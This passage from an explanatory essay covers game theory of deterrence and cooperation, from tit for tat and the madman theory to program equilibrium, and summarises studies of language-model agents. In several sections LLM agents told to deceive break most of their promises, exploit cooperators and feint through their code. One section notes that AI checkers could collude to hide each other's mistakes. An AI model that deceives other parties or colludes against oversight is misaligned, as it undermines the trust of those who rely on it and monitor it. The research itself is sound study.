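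Kennedy tried something similar in June 1963. He announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't either. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, welcomed the speech, and eight weeks later the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. The sequence fits Osgood's theory, but there are other explanations. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months earlier, and they had been negotiating a test ban since 1958.

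### Retaliation between language models

AI agents that deal with one another repeatedly can fall into the same feuds. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of a small language model, Gemma-3-12B, play 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used above. Each move had a 10% chance of flipping to the opposite of what the agent had chosen, and the agents knew this could happen. Some agents, which were neutral, were instructed only to maximise their own payoff. The researchers compared how these agents behaved when they could exchange messages and when they could not.

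In one game without messages, two neutral agents cooperated until round 6, when one defected to "probe the opponent's strategy". They then retaliated at different times, one returning to cooperation just as the other punished it for its previous move. By round 20 each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and they defected until the end. The first defection was deliberate, but an accidental one could have had the same effect.

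A long memory may make such feuds harder to end. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in four games of up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the agents could see. Seeing more of the past reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one model cooperated 92.1% of the time when it could see two past rounds and 20.6% when it could see 80. Cooperation largely recovered when the researchers replaced the record with an equally long invented history of cooperation, so the record's length wasn't the main cause of the decline. An agent that forgives an old defection may therefore still need to keep it out of later prompts.

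Messages helped neutral agents return to cooperation after mutual defection. In one of Tirapongprasert's games, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17. One then wrote that it hoped they could both cooperate from then on, and in round 18 they did. Across all the games between neutral agents and others, messages raised the chance that a neutral agent would return to cooperation after mutual defection from 9% to 22%. These agents had played much like harsh versions of tit for tat, including one that punishes each defection twice, but played more like forgiving versions once they could send messages. The messages were not binding, but neutral agents almost always kept their promises to cooperate, so the other side could treat an isolated defection as an accident.

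Other agents, told to deceive, broke 84% of their promises to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this gained them little, because the victim could see what they had done and stop cooperating with them.

Deception worked better in a four-player game in which each agent chose every round between harvesting apples for itself and cleaning up waste so that apples would keep growing for everyone. A deceptive agent playing with three benevolent ones earned 3.76 per round without messages and 7.13 with them, while the benevolent agents' average fell from 2.14 to 1.38. Deceptive agents had promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested. The others could not punish only the cheat, because if they stopped cleaning, they would lose their own apples too.

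## The case for staying unpredictable

An adversary who knows the limit on an agent's retaliation can predict the consequences of each move he makes, so some strategists prefer to be unpredictable. As a candidate in 2016, Donald Trump complained that the United States announced everything it did against the Islamic State, and concluded, "We have to be unpredictable." Seitz and Talmadge (2020), in *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability*, quote the remark and argue that the approach usually fails. But there are three arguments for it, which apply to different kinds of dispute.

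### When one side's gain is the other's loss

In a zero-sum game, one player gains what the other loses. Kellogg Insight's *Is an Unpredictable Leader Good for National Security?* (2017) gives the example of poker, where a player whose bluffs the others can recognise will lose. The best play in such games is often a mixed strategy, which means choosing between actions at random, with fixed probabilities.

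Suppose an airport has two terminals and enough police to guard one at a time. An attacker gains 3 if he strikes the main terminal while it is unguarded, 1 if he strikes the small one while it is unguarded, and nothing if he meets the police. If the police always guard the main terminal, he goes to the small one and gains 1. If they toss a coin each day to choose a terminal, he goes to the main one and expects to gain 1.5. If they guard the main terminal three days in four, chosen at random, he expects to gain 0.75 at either terminal, and no other plan gives him a lower expected gain.

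The police lose nothing if he finds out about the three-in-four rule, because neither terminal is then worth more than 0.75 to him. They lose only if he finds out where they will be today. The argument is therefore good against predictable acts but not against known policies, since a policy can include random choices.

Publishing a random policy can even help the agent that follows it. Suppose a factory gains 1 by breaking a rule unseen and loses 4 if an inspector catches it. If the inspector comes with probability p, the factory can expect

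(1 − p) × 1 − p × 4 = 1 − 5p

from a violation, so it complies when p is above 0.2. The table compares three policies that take about the same number of inspections:

| Inspection policy | What the factory expects | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Every fifth day, on a known schedule | 1 on each of the other four days | Breaks the rule four days in five |
| 21% of days at random, announced and believed | −0.05 per violation | Complies |
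| 21% of days at random, kept secret, and the factory guesses 10% | 0.5 per violation | Breaks the rule until it learns better |

The inspector has to keep inspecting after the policy has worked. Suppose a visit costs him 1 and catching a violation is worth 10 to him. Once every factory complies, his visits find nothing, and he would rather not make them. Factories that expect this will start breaking the rule again. If he can't commit to an inspection rate in advance, the equilibrium is for him to inspect 20% of the time and for factories to break the rule 10% of the time, which is just often enough to justify the cost of a visit. The violations stop if he commits in advance to inspecting 21% of the time, as a Stackelberg leader would.

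A random policy is also slow to check. Over 100 days, an inspector who keeps to 21% will usually make between 17 and 25 visits, and one who has quietly cut back to 15% will usually make between 11 and 19. A factory that counts 18 visits can't tell which inspector it has.

In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to randomize when they set up road checkpoints and where they sent dog patrols, with more weight on more valuable targets. Its designers assumed that attackers would watch the patrols and learn the probabilities. Attacks on any one airport are too rare to show how well the program works.

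### Training agents to be hard to model

AI researchers have begun to test whether learning agents should be easy or hard to predict. If a program that defends a computer network always responds to an attack in the same way, an attacker can learn the response and get around it. Shymanski, Nivison and Sen (2026), in *Surrogate-Augmented Deception in Reinforcement Learning (SAD-RL)*, trained agents to be harder to predict. After each practice game, a simple decision tree learned to predict the agent's moves, and the agent lost reward in proportion to the tree's accuracy. A weight between 0 and 1 set how much this penalty mattered relative to success at the task.

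In one task, the agent crossed a grid to reach a goal while an opponent that couldn't see the goal put obstacles in its way. In the other, a "minnow" had to get past a "shark" that moved at the same speed. The best balance between winning and being hard to predict came at a weight of 0.8 on the grid and 0.5 in the chase. In one game, a minnow trained at 0.5 swam briefly towards the shark, then curved away and slipped past it. Shymanski and colleagues also added random noise to an ordinary minnow's moves, but this didn't make it as hard to predict as the trained minnows, so they had learned more than to move erratically. But the opponents followed fixed rules and didn't learn during the games.

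Shymanski and Sen, in *SARL*, a follow-up from the same year, tested agents on the grid against an observer that did learn. Every ten games, it retrained its own decision tree on the agent's recent moves, and it tried to block the move it expected next. The weight now ran from −1, which rewarded the agent only for being hard to predict, to 1, which rewarded it only for being easy to predict. They trained five agents at each weight. The table gives averages for the last 100 of 1,000 test games:

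| Weight | Agent reached the goal | Observer predicted the move |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (hard to predict) | 12.6% | 77.0% |
| −0.8 | 21.2% | 76.9% |
| −0.5 | 27.8% | 70.3% |
| 0 (task only) | 18.0% | 80.6% |
| 0.5 | 24.2% | 72.7% |
| 0.8 | 9.2% | 78.3% |
| 1 (easy to predict) | 0.8% | 83.9% |

Agents with a moderate weight in either direction did better than agents trained only on the task, but the margins of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. The agents at the two extremes had no reward for reaching the goal, which explains at least part of their failure. The strangest result came from the agents trained at 0.5. They were rewarded for being easy to predict, yet the observer predicted them less well than it predicted the task-only agents.

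In the tests, the agents always took the move they rated highest, so they couldn't randomise as the airport police do. With enough data, the observer learned to predict at least 70% of their moves on average, however they were trained. The games were also contests in which an agent had nothing to gain from being understood. Shymanski and Sen suggest trying the method in cooperative games, where being understood might help an agent.

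### Advancing just short of the line

The second argument is that an agent that announces what it will not tolerate also reveals what it will tolerate. Schelling's example is a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Strategists call this gradual encroachment salami tactics, because the adversary takes one thin slice at a time.

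Suppose an adversary can take up to ten slices of territory, each worth 1 to him, and the defender will fight over one of them. If they fight, the adversary loses 5 and doesn't get that slice, but keeps the earlier ones. If he knows the defender will fight over the sixth slice, he takes five and stops.

Now suppose he knows only that the line is equally likely to be at any of the ten slices. The first slice carries a 10% risk of a fight. If nothing happens, the second carries an 11% risk, and the risk keeps growing. By the fifth slice it is one in six, and the gamble no longer favours him, so he takes four at most. His expected gain falls from 5 to 1. If he would lose 10 in a fight, he doesn't take even the first slice.

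The hidden line protects more territory, but in the version where the adversary loses 5 in a fight, it also leaves a 40% chance of a fight that a known line would have avoided. Hiding the line is worthwhile only if the defender has no better option. He could instead announce that he will fight over the first slice, which would protect everything if the adversary believed it. But the adversary often won't believe it, for the same reason that critics doubted massive retaliation.

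The defender could also answer every slice with a small penalty. If each penalty takes slightly more from the adversary than the 1 he gains, he has no reason to begin, and the defender can publish the whole schedule of penalties. Salami tactics are therefore an argument against a policy of doing nothing until an adversary crosses a line, but much less of one against known proportionate retaliation.

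The argument for unpredictability also works only if an adversary can approach the forbidden line gradually. Schelling observed that "no gas" is a simple rule for two armies to follow, whereas "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom. Using even a little poison gas breaks the simple rule, so an army gains little by keeping that rule vague.

### Threats that leave something to chance

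The third argument is that doubt can deter people whom a definite promise would reassure. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne describes a Jaguar Land Rover concept for a self-driving car with large cartoon eyes that turn towards pedestrians. He argues that if people knew such cars always stopped, they would step into the road whenever they liked. In his reading, the eyes make pedestrians unsure whether the car will stop, although it always will.

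Schelling used uncertainty to explain how a government can threaten a nuclear war that would destroy it too. He imagined two people roped together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can believably threaten to jump, but either can move closer to the edge, where both might slip. The one who is more afraid of slipping may then give in.

Suppose that war would do 100 units of harm to each of two countries, and that a disputed territory is worth 10 units to the first and 4 to the second. Neither would choose war over it, but the first would accept up to a 10% risk of war to get its way, and the second only up to 4%. If the first does something that creates a 5% risk of war that lasts until the dispute ends, such as sending warships into crowded waters, the second would rather give up the territory. If each country expects the other to give way sooner than it will, both may keep adding to the risk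 until war breaks out.

The second country gives way only because it knows about the risk, just as the factory complies because it knows how often inspectors come. Secrecy plays no part in this, but neither country can predict whether the war will break out.

Payne imagines an AI weapon that can escalate a conflict on its own and that its owner can't call back. Switching it on would be the kind of threat Schelling described, because even the owner wouldn't know how far the weapon would go. An enemy might well hesitate to provoke it. But if the enemy had already switched on a similar machine, neither government could back down, and machines don't feel fear the way people do.

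### The madman

In 1968 Richard Nixon told his adviser H. R. Haldeman that he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he "might do anything to stop the war". He called this the madman theory. According to the National Security Archive's *The Movement and the “Madman”* (2023), protests against the war forced him to give up plans to escalate it in the autumn of 1969. He secretly put nuclear forces around the world on alert instead.

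Nixon's government meant the alert to frighten the Soviet Union into pressing North Vietnam to negotiate. According to Seitz and Talmadge, it chose forces whose movements the American public and its allies wouldn't notice, which also made the message hard to read. Soviet leaders saw that some American forces had changed their status but had no idea why, and their position on Vietnam didn't change. The alert also led to a near-accident with a bomber carrying nuclear weapons.

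A leader who plays the madman also has to be believable. Khrushchev pounded tables and made drunken nuclear threats over Berlin in 1958. Nixon, then vice-president, met him and decided it was mostly a performance. Khrushchev eventually backed down. Ten years later, Soviet officials knew Nixon as a shrewd politician, and one remarked that Nixon regularly exaggerated his intentions.

For a threat to work, people must believe they will be spared if they comply, and even a convincing madman has trouble assuring them of that. The economist Sandeep Baliga told Kellogg Insight that people have no reason to change their behaviour for a leader who might do something crazy whatever they do. A madman whose threats worked would have to be dangerous to those who defy him and accommodating to those who comply, and then, Baliga said, "he's no longer mad". He would be following a conditional policy, which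 works better the more clearly others understand it.

McManus (2019), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, tested the theory on many international disputes, using news reports to identify leaders with a reputation for madness. McManus (2020) later corrected a coding error in the results. Other countries were more likely to start a military dispute with a leader who had such a reputation, especially a strong one. This held when she used only non-US sources and when she compared these leaders with others in similar circumstances. She used each leader's reputation from the previous year and allowed for recent disputes, but newspapers may still call a leader mad because he is already heading for a conflict.

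Within a dispute, opponents were more likely to respond with military action of their own if the leader who started it had a strong reputation for madness. That finding is less certain, because it rests on only about 14 of the 759 disputes and disappears when she leaves out news reports' quotations of other people. A slight reputation for madness did seem to help when the leader's country held less than about 40% of the two countries' combined military power. This fits the problem of assurance, because a weak country is less able to make more demands later.

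Other research is more favorable to the theory. Schwartz's *Madman or Mad Genius?* (2023) reports five survey experiments, which found that perceived madness gives a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries but significantly reduces support at home. The Center for the National Interest's *US Grand Strategy and the Madman Theory* (2026) presents a book by James Boys, who argues that calculated irrationality can terrify adversaries into submission, though at enormous risk.

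Wild threats become less effective when repeated. Sukin and Seitz (2026) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence Needs to Account for Domestic Politics* that frequent nuclear bluster has weakened the credibility of the leaders who use it, and they compare Vladimir Putin to the boy who cried wolf. An agent that makes many wild threats and carries out none becomes predictable, because others learn to expect that it won't follow through.

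### Doubt about weapons

The case for keeping others in doubt is stronger when the doubt is about what an agent has than when it is about whether the agent is sane. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small country that may have built weapons of mass destruction and a big power deciding whether to attack it. The small country can refuse inspections. It doesn't know whether the big power's leader is a dove, who never attacks; a hawk, who always attacks; or an opportunist, who attacks only if he thinks the country is probably unarmed.

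In a simplified version of the model, suppose that 40% of possible leaders are doves, 40% are opportunists and 20% are hawks. If attacked, the small country loses 10 if it is unarmed and 4 if it is armed. A weapons programme costs 2 and always succeeds. If inspectors always reveal whether the country is armed, an unarmed country faces a 60% chance of attack and an expected loss of 6. An armed one faces a 20% chance of attack and an expected loss of 0.8, plus the 2 it spent on weapons. The country therefore arms, because its total expected loss is 2.8 instead of 6.

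Without inspections, building weapons can't scare anyone off, because the big power doesn't know whether they exist. Weapons only reduce the damage from an attack by 6, so they are worth their cost only if the chance of attack is at least one third. In equilibrium, that chance is exactly one third. The small country doesn't always arm, but it does so often enough that two-thirds of the opportunists hold back, so refusing inspections partly takes the place of building weapons.

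Baliga and Sjöström argue that an armed country can put itself at risk by showing its weapons, even if it seems to have good reason to show them. A big power also worries that some rulers are reckless enough to share their weapons with terrorists. If it takes openness as a sign of recklessness, it may attack a country it would otherwise have left alone.

Doves and hawks both benefit from ambiguity, because they would act the same way whatever inspectors found, and they face fewer weapons. Opportunists may prefer inspections, because without them they sometimes attack a country that turns out to be armed. These mistakes hurt the small country too. In the example, its expected loss is 3.3 under ambiguity but only 2.8 with inspections. With some other numbers, everyone is better off under ambiguity, but only if weapons are expensive enough that ambiguity makes the small country much less likely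 to build them.

The model also has an equilibrium in which the big power first says whether it wants inspections. Some opportunists demand them. Hawks and doves both sound conciliatory because neither wants to give the small country a reason to arm, so a conciliatory tone is poor evidence of peaceful intentions.

Saddam Hussein tried this kind of deterrence, but it failed when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. Baliga and Sjöström recount that he told his inner circle Iraq had no such weapons, but refused to remove the outside world's doubts because he thought the truth would encourage his enemies to attack. Hummel (2015), in *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, models a country with one adversary that would attack if the country were weak and another that would attack first if it were growing strong. Iraq was in a similar position between Iran and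 the United States. If he had faced only one of them, Saddam might have done better to end the doubt about whether Iraq had the weapons.

A protector can also be vague about its own intentions, as the United States has been for decades about whether it would defend Taiwan. *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* argues that this can deter better than a firm promise. A promise to defend Taiwan might lead it to spend less on its own defence, and a promise to stay out would invite a Chinese attack. The argument assumes that neither government can put odds on what the United States will do, and that each plans for the answer it likes least, so China acts as if the United States would fight and Taiwan acts as if it wouldn't. A Chinese leader who instead assumed the United States would stay out would be more likely to attack than one who believed a US promise to defend Taiwan.

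## The case for policies written as readable programs

In the last of the six views, each side writes its policy as a computer program and shows it to the other before either acts. A government that stays vague about Taiwan does the opposite, hoping to gain by keeping others unsure of its policy.

Readable programs could allow cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma that is played only once. A player can't base her move on her opponent's because she doesn't see it in time, but her program can read his program and base its move on the rule it finds there.

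### Program equilibrium

In a program game, the players don't choose moves directly. Each submits a program, which receives the code of the other player's program and then outputs a move. Let u₁(p, q) be the first player's payoff when she submits program p and the second player submits q, and let u₂(p, q) be his. The pair (p, q) is a program equilibrium if

u₁(p, q) ≥ u₁(p′, q) and u₂(p, q) ≥ u₂(p, q′)

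for every program p′ or q′ that they could have submitted instead. In other words, neither player gains by replacing only his or her own program. The definition assumes that every program eventually stops and outputs a move.

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz coined the term "program equilibrium" in 2004, although *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) traces program games back to 1984. The idea can also apply to human institutions. One company can read another's bylaws, as Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) point out in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies program games at Carnegie Mellon University, said in an interview with Daniel Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that a rule such as refusing to negotiate with terrorists is in some sense part of a country's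 source code.

### Cooperating only with a copy

The simplest program that makes cooperation stable compares the other program's text with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise.

If both players submit this program, each earns 3 with the payoffs used earlier. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who deviated earns at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore a program equilibrium of a game played once, although it is not an equilibrium when the players choose their moves directly.

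The comparison is too strict. Someone might add a space, or express the same policy in other words, such as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), by Andrew Critch, gives the example of a comment, a note in the code that doesn't affect what the program does. In each case the two programs defect against each other, even though the people who wrote them had the same intentions.

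Players who can talk beforehand can agree on the exact text of their programs, but strangers who write theirs years apart can't, and longer programs can differ in many more ways. Looser comparisons can be exploited. Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which many entries searched the opponent's code for particular words. As he remembered it, the winning program contained those words but defected.

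### Cooperating on proof

A sturdier program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written. Mihály Bárász and colleagues proposed using mathematical logic for this in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Critch and his co-authors call their version DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all proofs up to a fixed length for one showing that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

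No opponent can exploit DUPOC as long as DUPOC's logical system proves only true statements, because DUPOC cooperates only after proving that its opponent will too. It defects against a program that always defects, since no such proof exists, and cooperates with one that always cooperates, since the proof is short.

It's much harder to see what happens when DUPOC meets a copy of itself. Each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so a proof would apparently have to contain a proof about a proof, without end. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what would happen. After a few minutes' discussion, around 95% predicted that neither program would find a proof and both would defect.

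Both cooperate if they search through long enough proofs, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. A logical system can't, in general, prove that everything it proves is true. Löb proved that if the system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" about a particular statement, then it can prove the statement itself.

If the statement "both programs cooperate" had a short enough proof, both DUPOCs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. Anyone who reads their code can prove this conditional, which is the premise Löb's theorem requires. By the theorem, there is a proof that both programs cooperate, so both DUPOCs find it and cooperate.

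The theorem's proof avoids the endless chain with a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "If L is provable, then both programs cooperate."

1. Suppose that L has a proof. By checking it, one can also prove that L is provable. Since L says that both programs cooperate if L is provable, there is now a proof that both cooperate.
2. Both programs find that proof, so they cooperate.
3. Steps 1 and 2 show that if L is provable, both programs cooperate. That is what L says, so they amount to a proof of L.
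4. L is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate.

Bárász and his colleagues gave their programs unlimited time to search for proofs. Critch's 2016 paper extended the theorem to programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length. The two programs don't need the same limit. A stray space or comment in the code no longer matters, because a proof about what a program does still holds after such changes.

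DUPOC also gives other players a reason to write clear code. It cooperates only when it can verify that the other program will cooperate, so it defects against a program whose code is too complex to analyse, even if that program would have cooperated.

Searching through all proofs in alphabetical order would take far too long, but programmers could write both programs to try the known proof first. Large neural networks are a more serious obstacle because, as Cooper and colleagues note, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what such a network will do.

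### The trusting program

DUPOC has a mirror image called CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". It cooperates by default and never defects against a program that cooperates with it. One might expect two CUPODs to cooperate more readily than two DUPOCs.

Instead, they defect against each other, because Löb's theorem applies just as well to the statement "both programs defect". If that statement had a short proof, both CUPODs would find it and defect. By the theorem, the statement is therefore provable, and they do defect. The programs bring about whichever outcome they search for a proof of, whether or not it is better for the players.

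Critch and his co-authors recommend that institutions change their policies and culture before they become transparent, so that they cooperate once they are confident that the other side will. Two organisations may cooperate mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal. If they become transparent without first making these changes, each may learn enough to predict that the other will defect, and so defect first.

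In 2022 nobody could prove what happens when DUPOC plays against CUPOD. Critch and his co-authors guessed that DUPOC would defect and CUPOD would cooperate. The symmetry between the two programs is incomplete, because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs doesn't swap them in the logical system that the programs use to check proofs. So the obvious argument, that opposite programs should make opposite moves, wasn't enough to prove the guess.

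*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* solves the problem by building a logical system that treats the two moves alike. The system represents the moves by two symbols and assumes only that one stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Swapping the symbols throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length, and swapping them throughout DUPOC's code gives CUPOD's. When the two programs meet, a search by DUPOC therefore succeeds if and only if the mirror-image search by CUPOD does, so they must make opposite moves. Since DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

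With the usual payoffs, DUPOC earns 5 and CUPOD earns 0. CUPOD would defect if it could prove that DUPOC will defect. But DUPOC defects only because its search for a proof of cooperation fails, and CUPOD can't prove that failure within its own search limit.

The researchers checked the result in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The project took about two months and 159,000 lines of code, most of which AI agents wrote. It also showed that one worked example in the 2022 paper was wrong. Some matches remain undecided, because a proof that a search will fail may be longer than the search itself allowed.

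The same researchers had eight programs play one another, including DUPOC, CUPOD and programs that always cooperate or always defect. Some equilibria were fully cooperative, one was partly cooperative, and others consisted entirely of defection. The researchers then simulated populations in which the more successful programs spread. Every population that started from a random mix ended in full cooperation. DUPOC appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium among these programs because it cooperates with itself and leaves defectors with nothing to gain.

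Cooperation between AI systems can be bad for everyone else. If developers use one system to catch another's mistakes, the two could cooperate to hide those mistakes. The researchers call this collusion, and it was their main reason for studying such programs.

### Running the other program

A program can also predict what its opponent will do by running the opponent's code. But if two programs each begin by running the other, neither will finish.

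In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) found a simple solution. With some small probability, his program cooperates without examining its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent's program would play against it and copies that move.

If the probability is 5% and two such programs meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first again. At each step there is a 5% chance that the current program cooperates outright, so the chain lasts for 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20, runs on average. Each earlier program in the chain then copies that cooperation, back to the first, so the two programs always cooperate.

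A program that always defects does much worse. It meets cooperation 5% of the time and defection the other 95%, so it earns

0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2,

when it could have earned 3 by cooperating. The choice of probability involves a trade-off between speed and safety:

| Chance of cooperating outright | Average runs before the chain ends | What a constant defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1.04 |
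| 5% | 20 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 5 | 1.8 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 2.33 |
| 50% | 2 | 3 |

As with generous tit for tat, an opponent gains by defecting occasionally if the chance is above one third, and by always defecting if it is above one half. Oesterheld compares his program to ordinary tit for tat, with the simulation taking the place of the previous round.

This method doesn't require understanding the opponent's code, so it could work with a neural network. Oesterheld showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) that it also leads to mutual cooperation with programs that look for proofs. One such program cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will too". This is easy to prove about Oesterheld's program, which either cooperates outright or copies its opponent's move, so both programs cooperate.

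One drawback is that Oesterheld's program also cooperates with a program that would have cooperated no matter what. Filan thought this "pretty sad", since defecting would have earned more. Oesterheld replied that a strategic opponent might have submitted a naive-looking program as a test, with other programs ready to punish anyone who exploits it. He agreed that it would be better to cooperate only when the opponent's cooperation depends on it, but said this was hard to achieve.

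Simulation also becomes harder with more players. If each program runs two others 95% of the time, every run starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the number of runs can grow forever. Cooper and his co-authors solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines in advance how many levels of simulation to run. Each program can then run all the others and is sure to finish.

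### Unequal bargains

Readable programs can enforce other bargains besides fair cooperation. Tennenholtz proved what game theorists call a folk theorem, a result about the full range of outcomes that an equilibrium can support. He showed that a set of average payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium if the players can produce it by choosing their moves independently, at random if necessary, and if each player gets at least as much as he could secure when the others tried to minimize his payoff.

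In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the worst that an opponent can do is defect, which still leaves a player with 1. Any feasible bargain that gives both players at least 1 can therefore be an equilibrium, including some very lopsided ones. Oesterheld's example is a bargain in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time. With the payoffs used here, the first player earns

0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8,

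while the second earns

0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8.

The second player enforces this with a program that defects unless the first player submits the agreed program. If she submits anything else, she earns at most 1. The second player could demand more, since he has to cooperate only a third of the time to leave her with 1, and he would then earn about 4.33.

A program that others can read and trust is therefore a good tool for extortion as well as cooperation. The same threat enforces both fair and unfair bargains, since in each case the program defects if the other player doesn't submit what it requires. The theorem also allows mutual defection, because two programs that always defect are in equilibrium. It doesn't determine which of these outcomes the players will reach.

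### The race to submit first

It matters a lot who submits a program first, because a player who commits to a conditional choice before the other has decided is in the position of the Stackelberg leader described earlier. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea of such commitments to Schelling, who wrote in 1956 that a bargainer making a threat "must commit himself to a conditional choice".

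Suppose each player can submit one of two programs. The demanding program cooperates 60% of the time with a program that always cooperates with it, and defects against all others. The flexible program cooperates with a copy of itself, but gives in to a demanding one. Each cell shows the first player's payoff and then the second's:

| | Second player flexible | Second player demanding |
|---|---|---|
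| **First player flexible** | 3, 3 | 1.8, 3.8 |
| **First player demanding** | 3.8, 1.8 | 1, 1 |

If the first player has already submitted the demanding program, the second does better by being flexible and accepting 1.8. Each player therefore wants to make demands first. If both rush to submit demanding programs before reading each other's, they both defect and earn 1. This is the commitment race that worried Clifton, and it resembles Schelling's house sale by letter, in which two binding offers cross in the post.

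DUPOC can protect a player against such demands, but only if her opponent expects her to use it when he writes his program. DUPOC defects against a program that sometimes defects at random, because it can't prove that the program will cooperate. An opponent who knows this before choosing has nothing to gain from a demanding program. But if he has already submitted one, she would earn 1 by answering with DUPOC, instead of the 1.8 she would get by accepting his demand.

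*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) says that institutions can support cooperation by making conditional commitments binding. An institution that collected both players' programs and opened them at the same time would also remove the advantage of going first. But two demanding programs could still clash, because neither player would have seen the other's program in time to give way.

### Language models as players

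Program games remained almost entirely theoretical for decades. One obstacle, as *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out, is that players may be unwilling to reveal their code, or unable to reveal it in a form that others can use. Trading firms, for example, already use programs that trade with one another, but each firm has good reason to hide its code.

Most learned policies consist of millions of numbers in a neural network, which another agent can't interpret. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, propose having a language model write its policy as ordinary code. Another model can then read the code and write a policy in response. They used this method to solve several simple coordination games and a task in which agents had to gather food together.

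Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well language models read such code. They gave models 239 human-written strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict, from the code alone, whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names hidden and 84% of the time with every name in the code replaced by a meaningless string, so it wasn't just recognising famous strategies by their labels. Strategies that used random choices were harder to predict.

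A model that judges programs correctly 88% of the time might be accurate enough to support cooperation. Suppose a player cooperates only when the model judges the opponent's program to be cooperative, and the model is equally accurate about cooperators and defectors. An opponent who cooperates then has an expected payoff of 0.88 × 3, or 2.64, while one who defects has an expected payoff of 0.12 × 5 + 0.88 × 1, or 1.48. Cooperation is the better choice as long as the model is right more than about 71% of the time.

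However, the benchmark is an easier test than this calculation requires. Nobody wrote the 239 strategies to fool a reader, and a program that always cooperates with a harmless opponent may treat a more suspicious one differently.

The researchers then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs and play against each other. They told cooperative agents to earn as much as they could without deceiving or exploiting anyone. They told selfish agents only to earn as much as they could, and deceptive agents could also mislead their opponents through their code. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, each agent wrote a program that played ten rounds, and from the second stage on, it could first study the opponent's previous program.

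They played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins of two colours. A player gains 1 for taking a coin of her own colour, but loses 2 whenever her opponent takes one. Players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

Selfish, deceptive and cooperative agents all generally earned most when they faced cooperative agents. Selfish and deceptive agents exploited cooperative agents only moderately. The cooperative agents often wrote defences against what they had seen in the opponent's last program. Deceptive agents tried to exploit others the most and were the only ones to use feints often, but they didn't earn much more than their opponents.

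Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used these payoffs to simulate populations in which the more successful types spread. In the Coin Game, selfish agents took over from every starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones, so the outcome depended on the starting mix. Cooperative agents may have done better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because tit for tat is easy to write and works well, while sharing the coins on a grid takes a more complicated program.

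The programs also made little use of their ability to read the opponent's code, which is the distinguishing feature of program games. They examined it most in the first stage and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and relied mostly on the opponent's past moves. The code still influenced play, because each agent read the other's previous program before writing a new one. But the results are closer to those of an Axelrod tournament in which players can revise their entries than to a test of Tennenholtz's theory.

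### Programs that learn

A language model can rewrite its program in one step, whereas most neural networks learn through many small adjustments. In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) studied whether selfish agents that learn through small adjustments would come to cooperate.

In their basic model, each player sets one number. A formula then turns both players' numbers into each player's chance of cooperating:

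chance of cooperating = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(own number + γ × other's number)).

The factor γ measures how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's number, with zero meaning no response. Both numbers start near zero, so each player cooperates about half the time at first. Each player then keeps adjusting their own number in whichever direction raises their own payoff.

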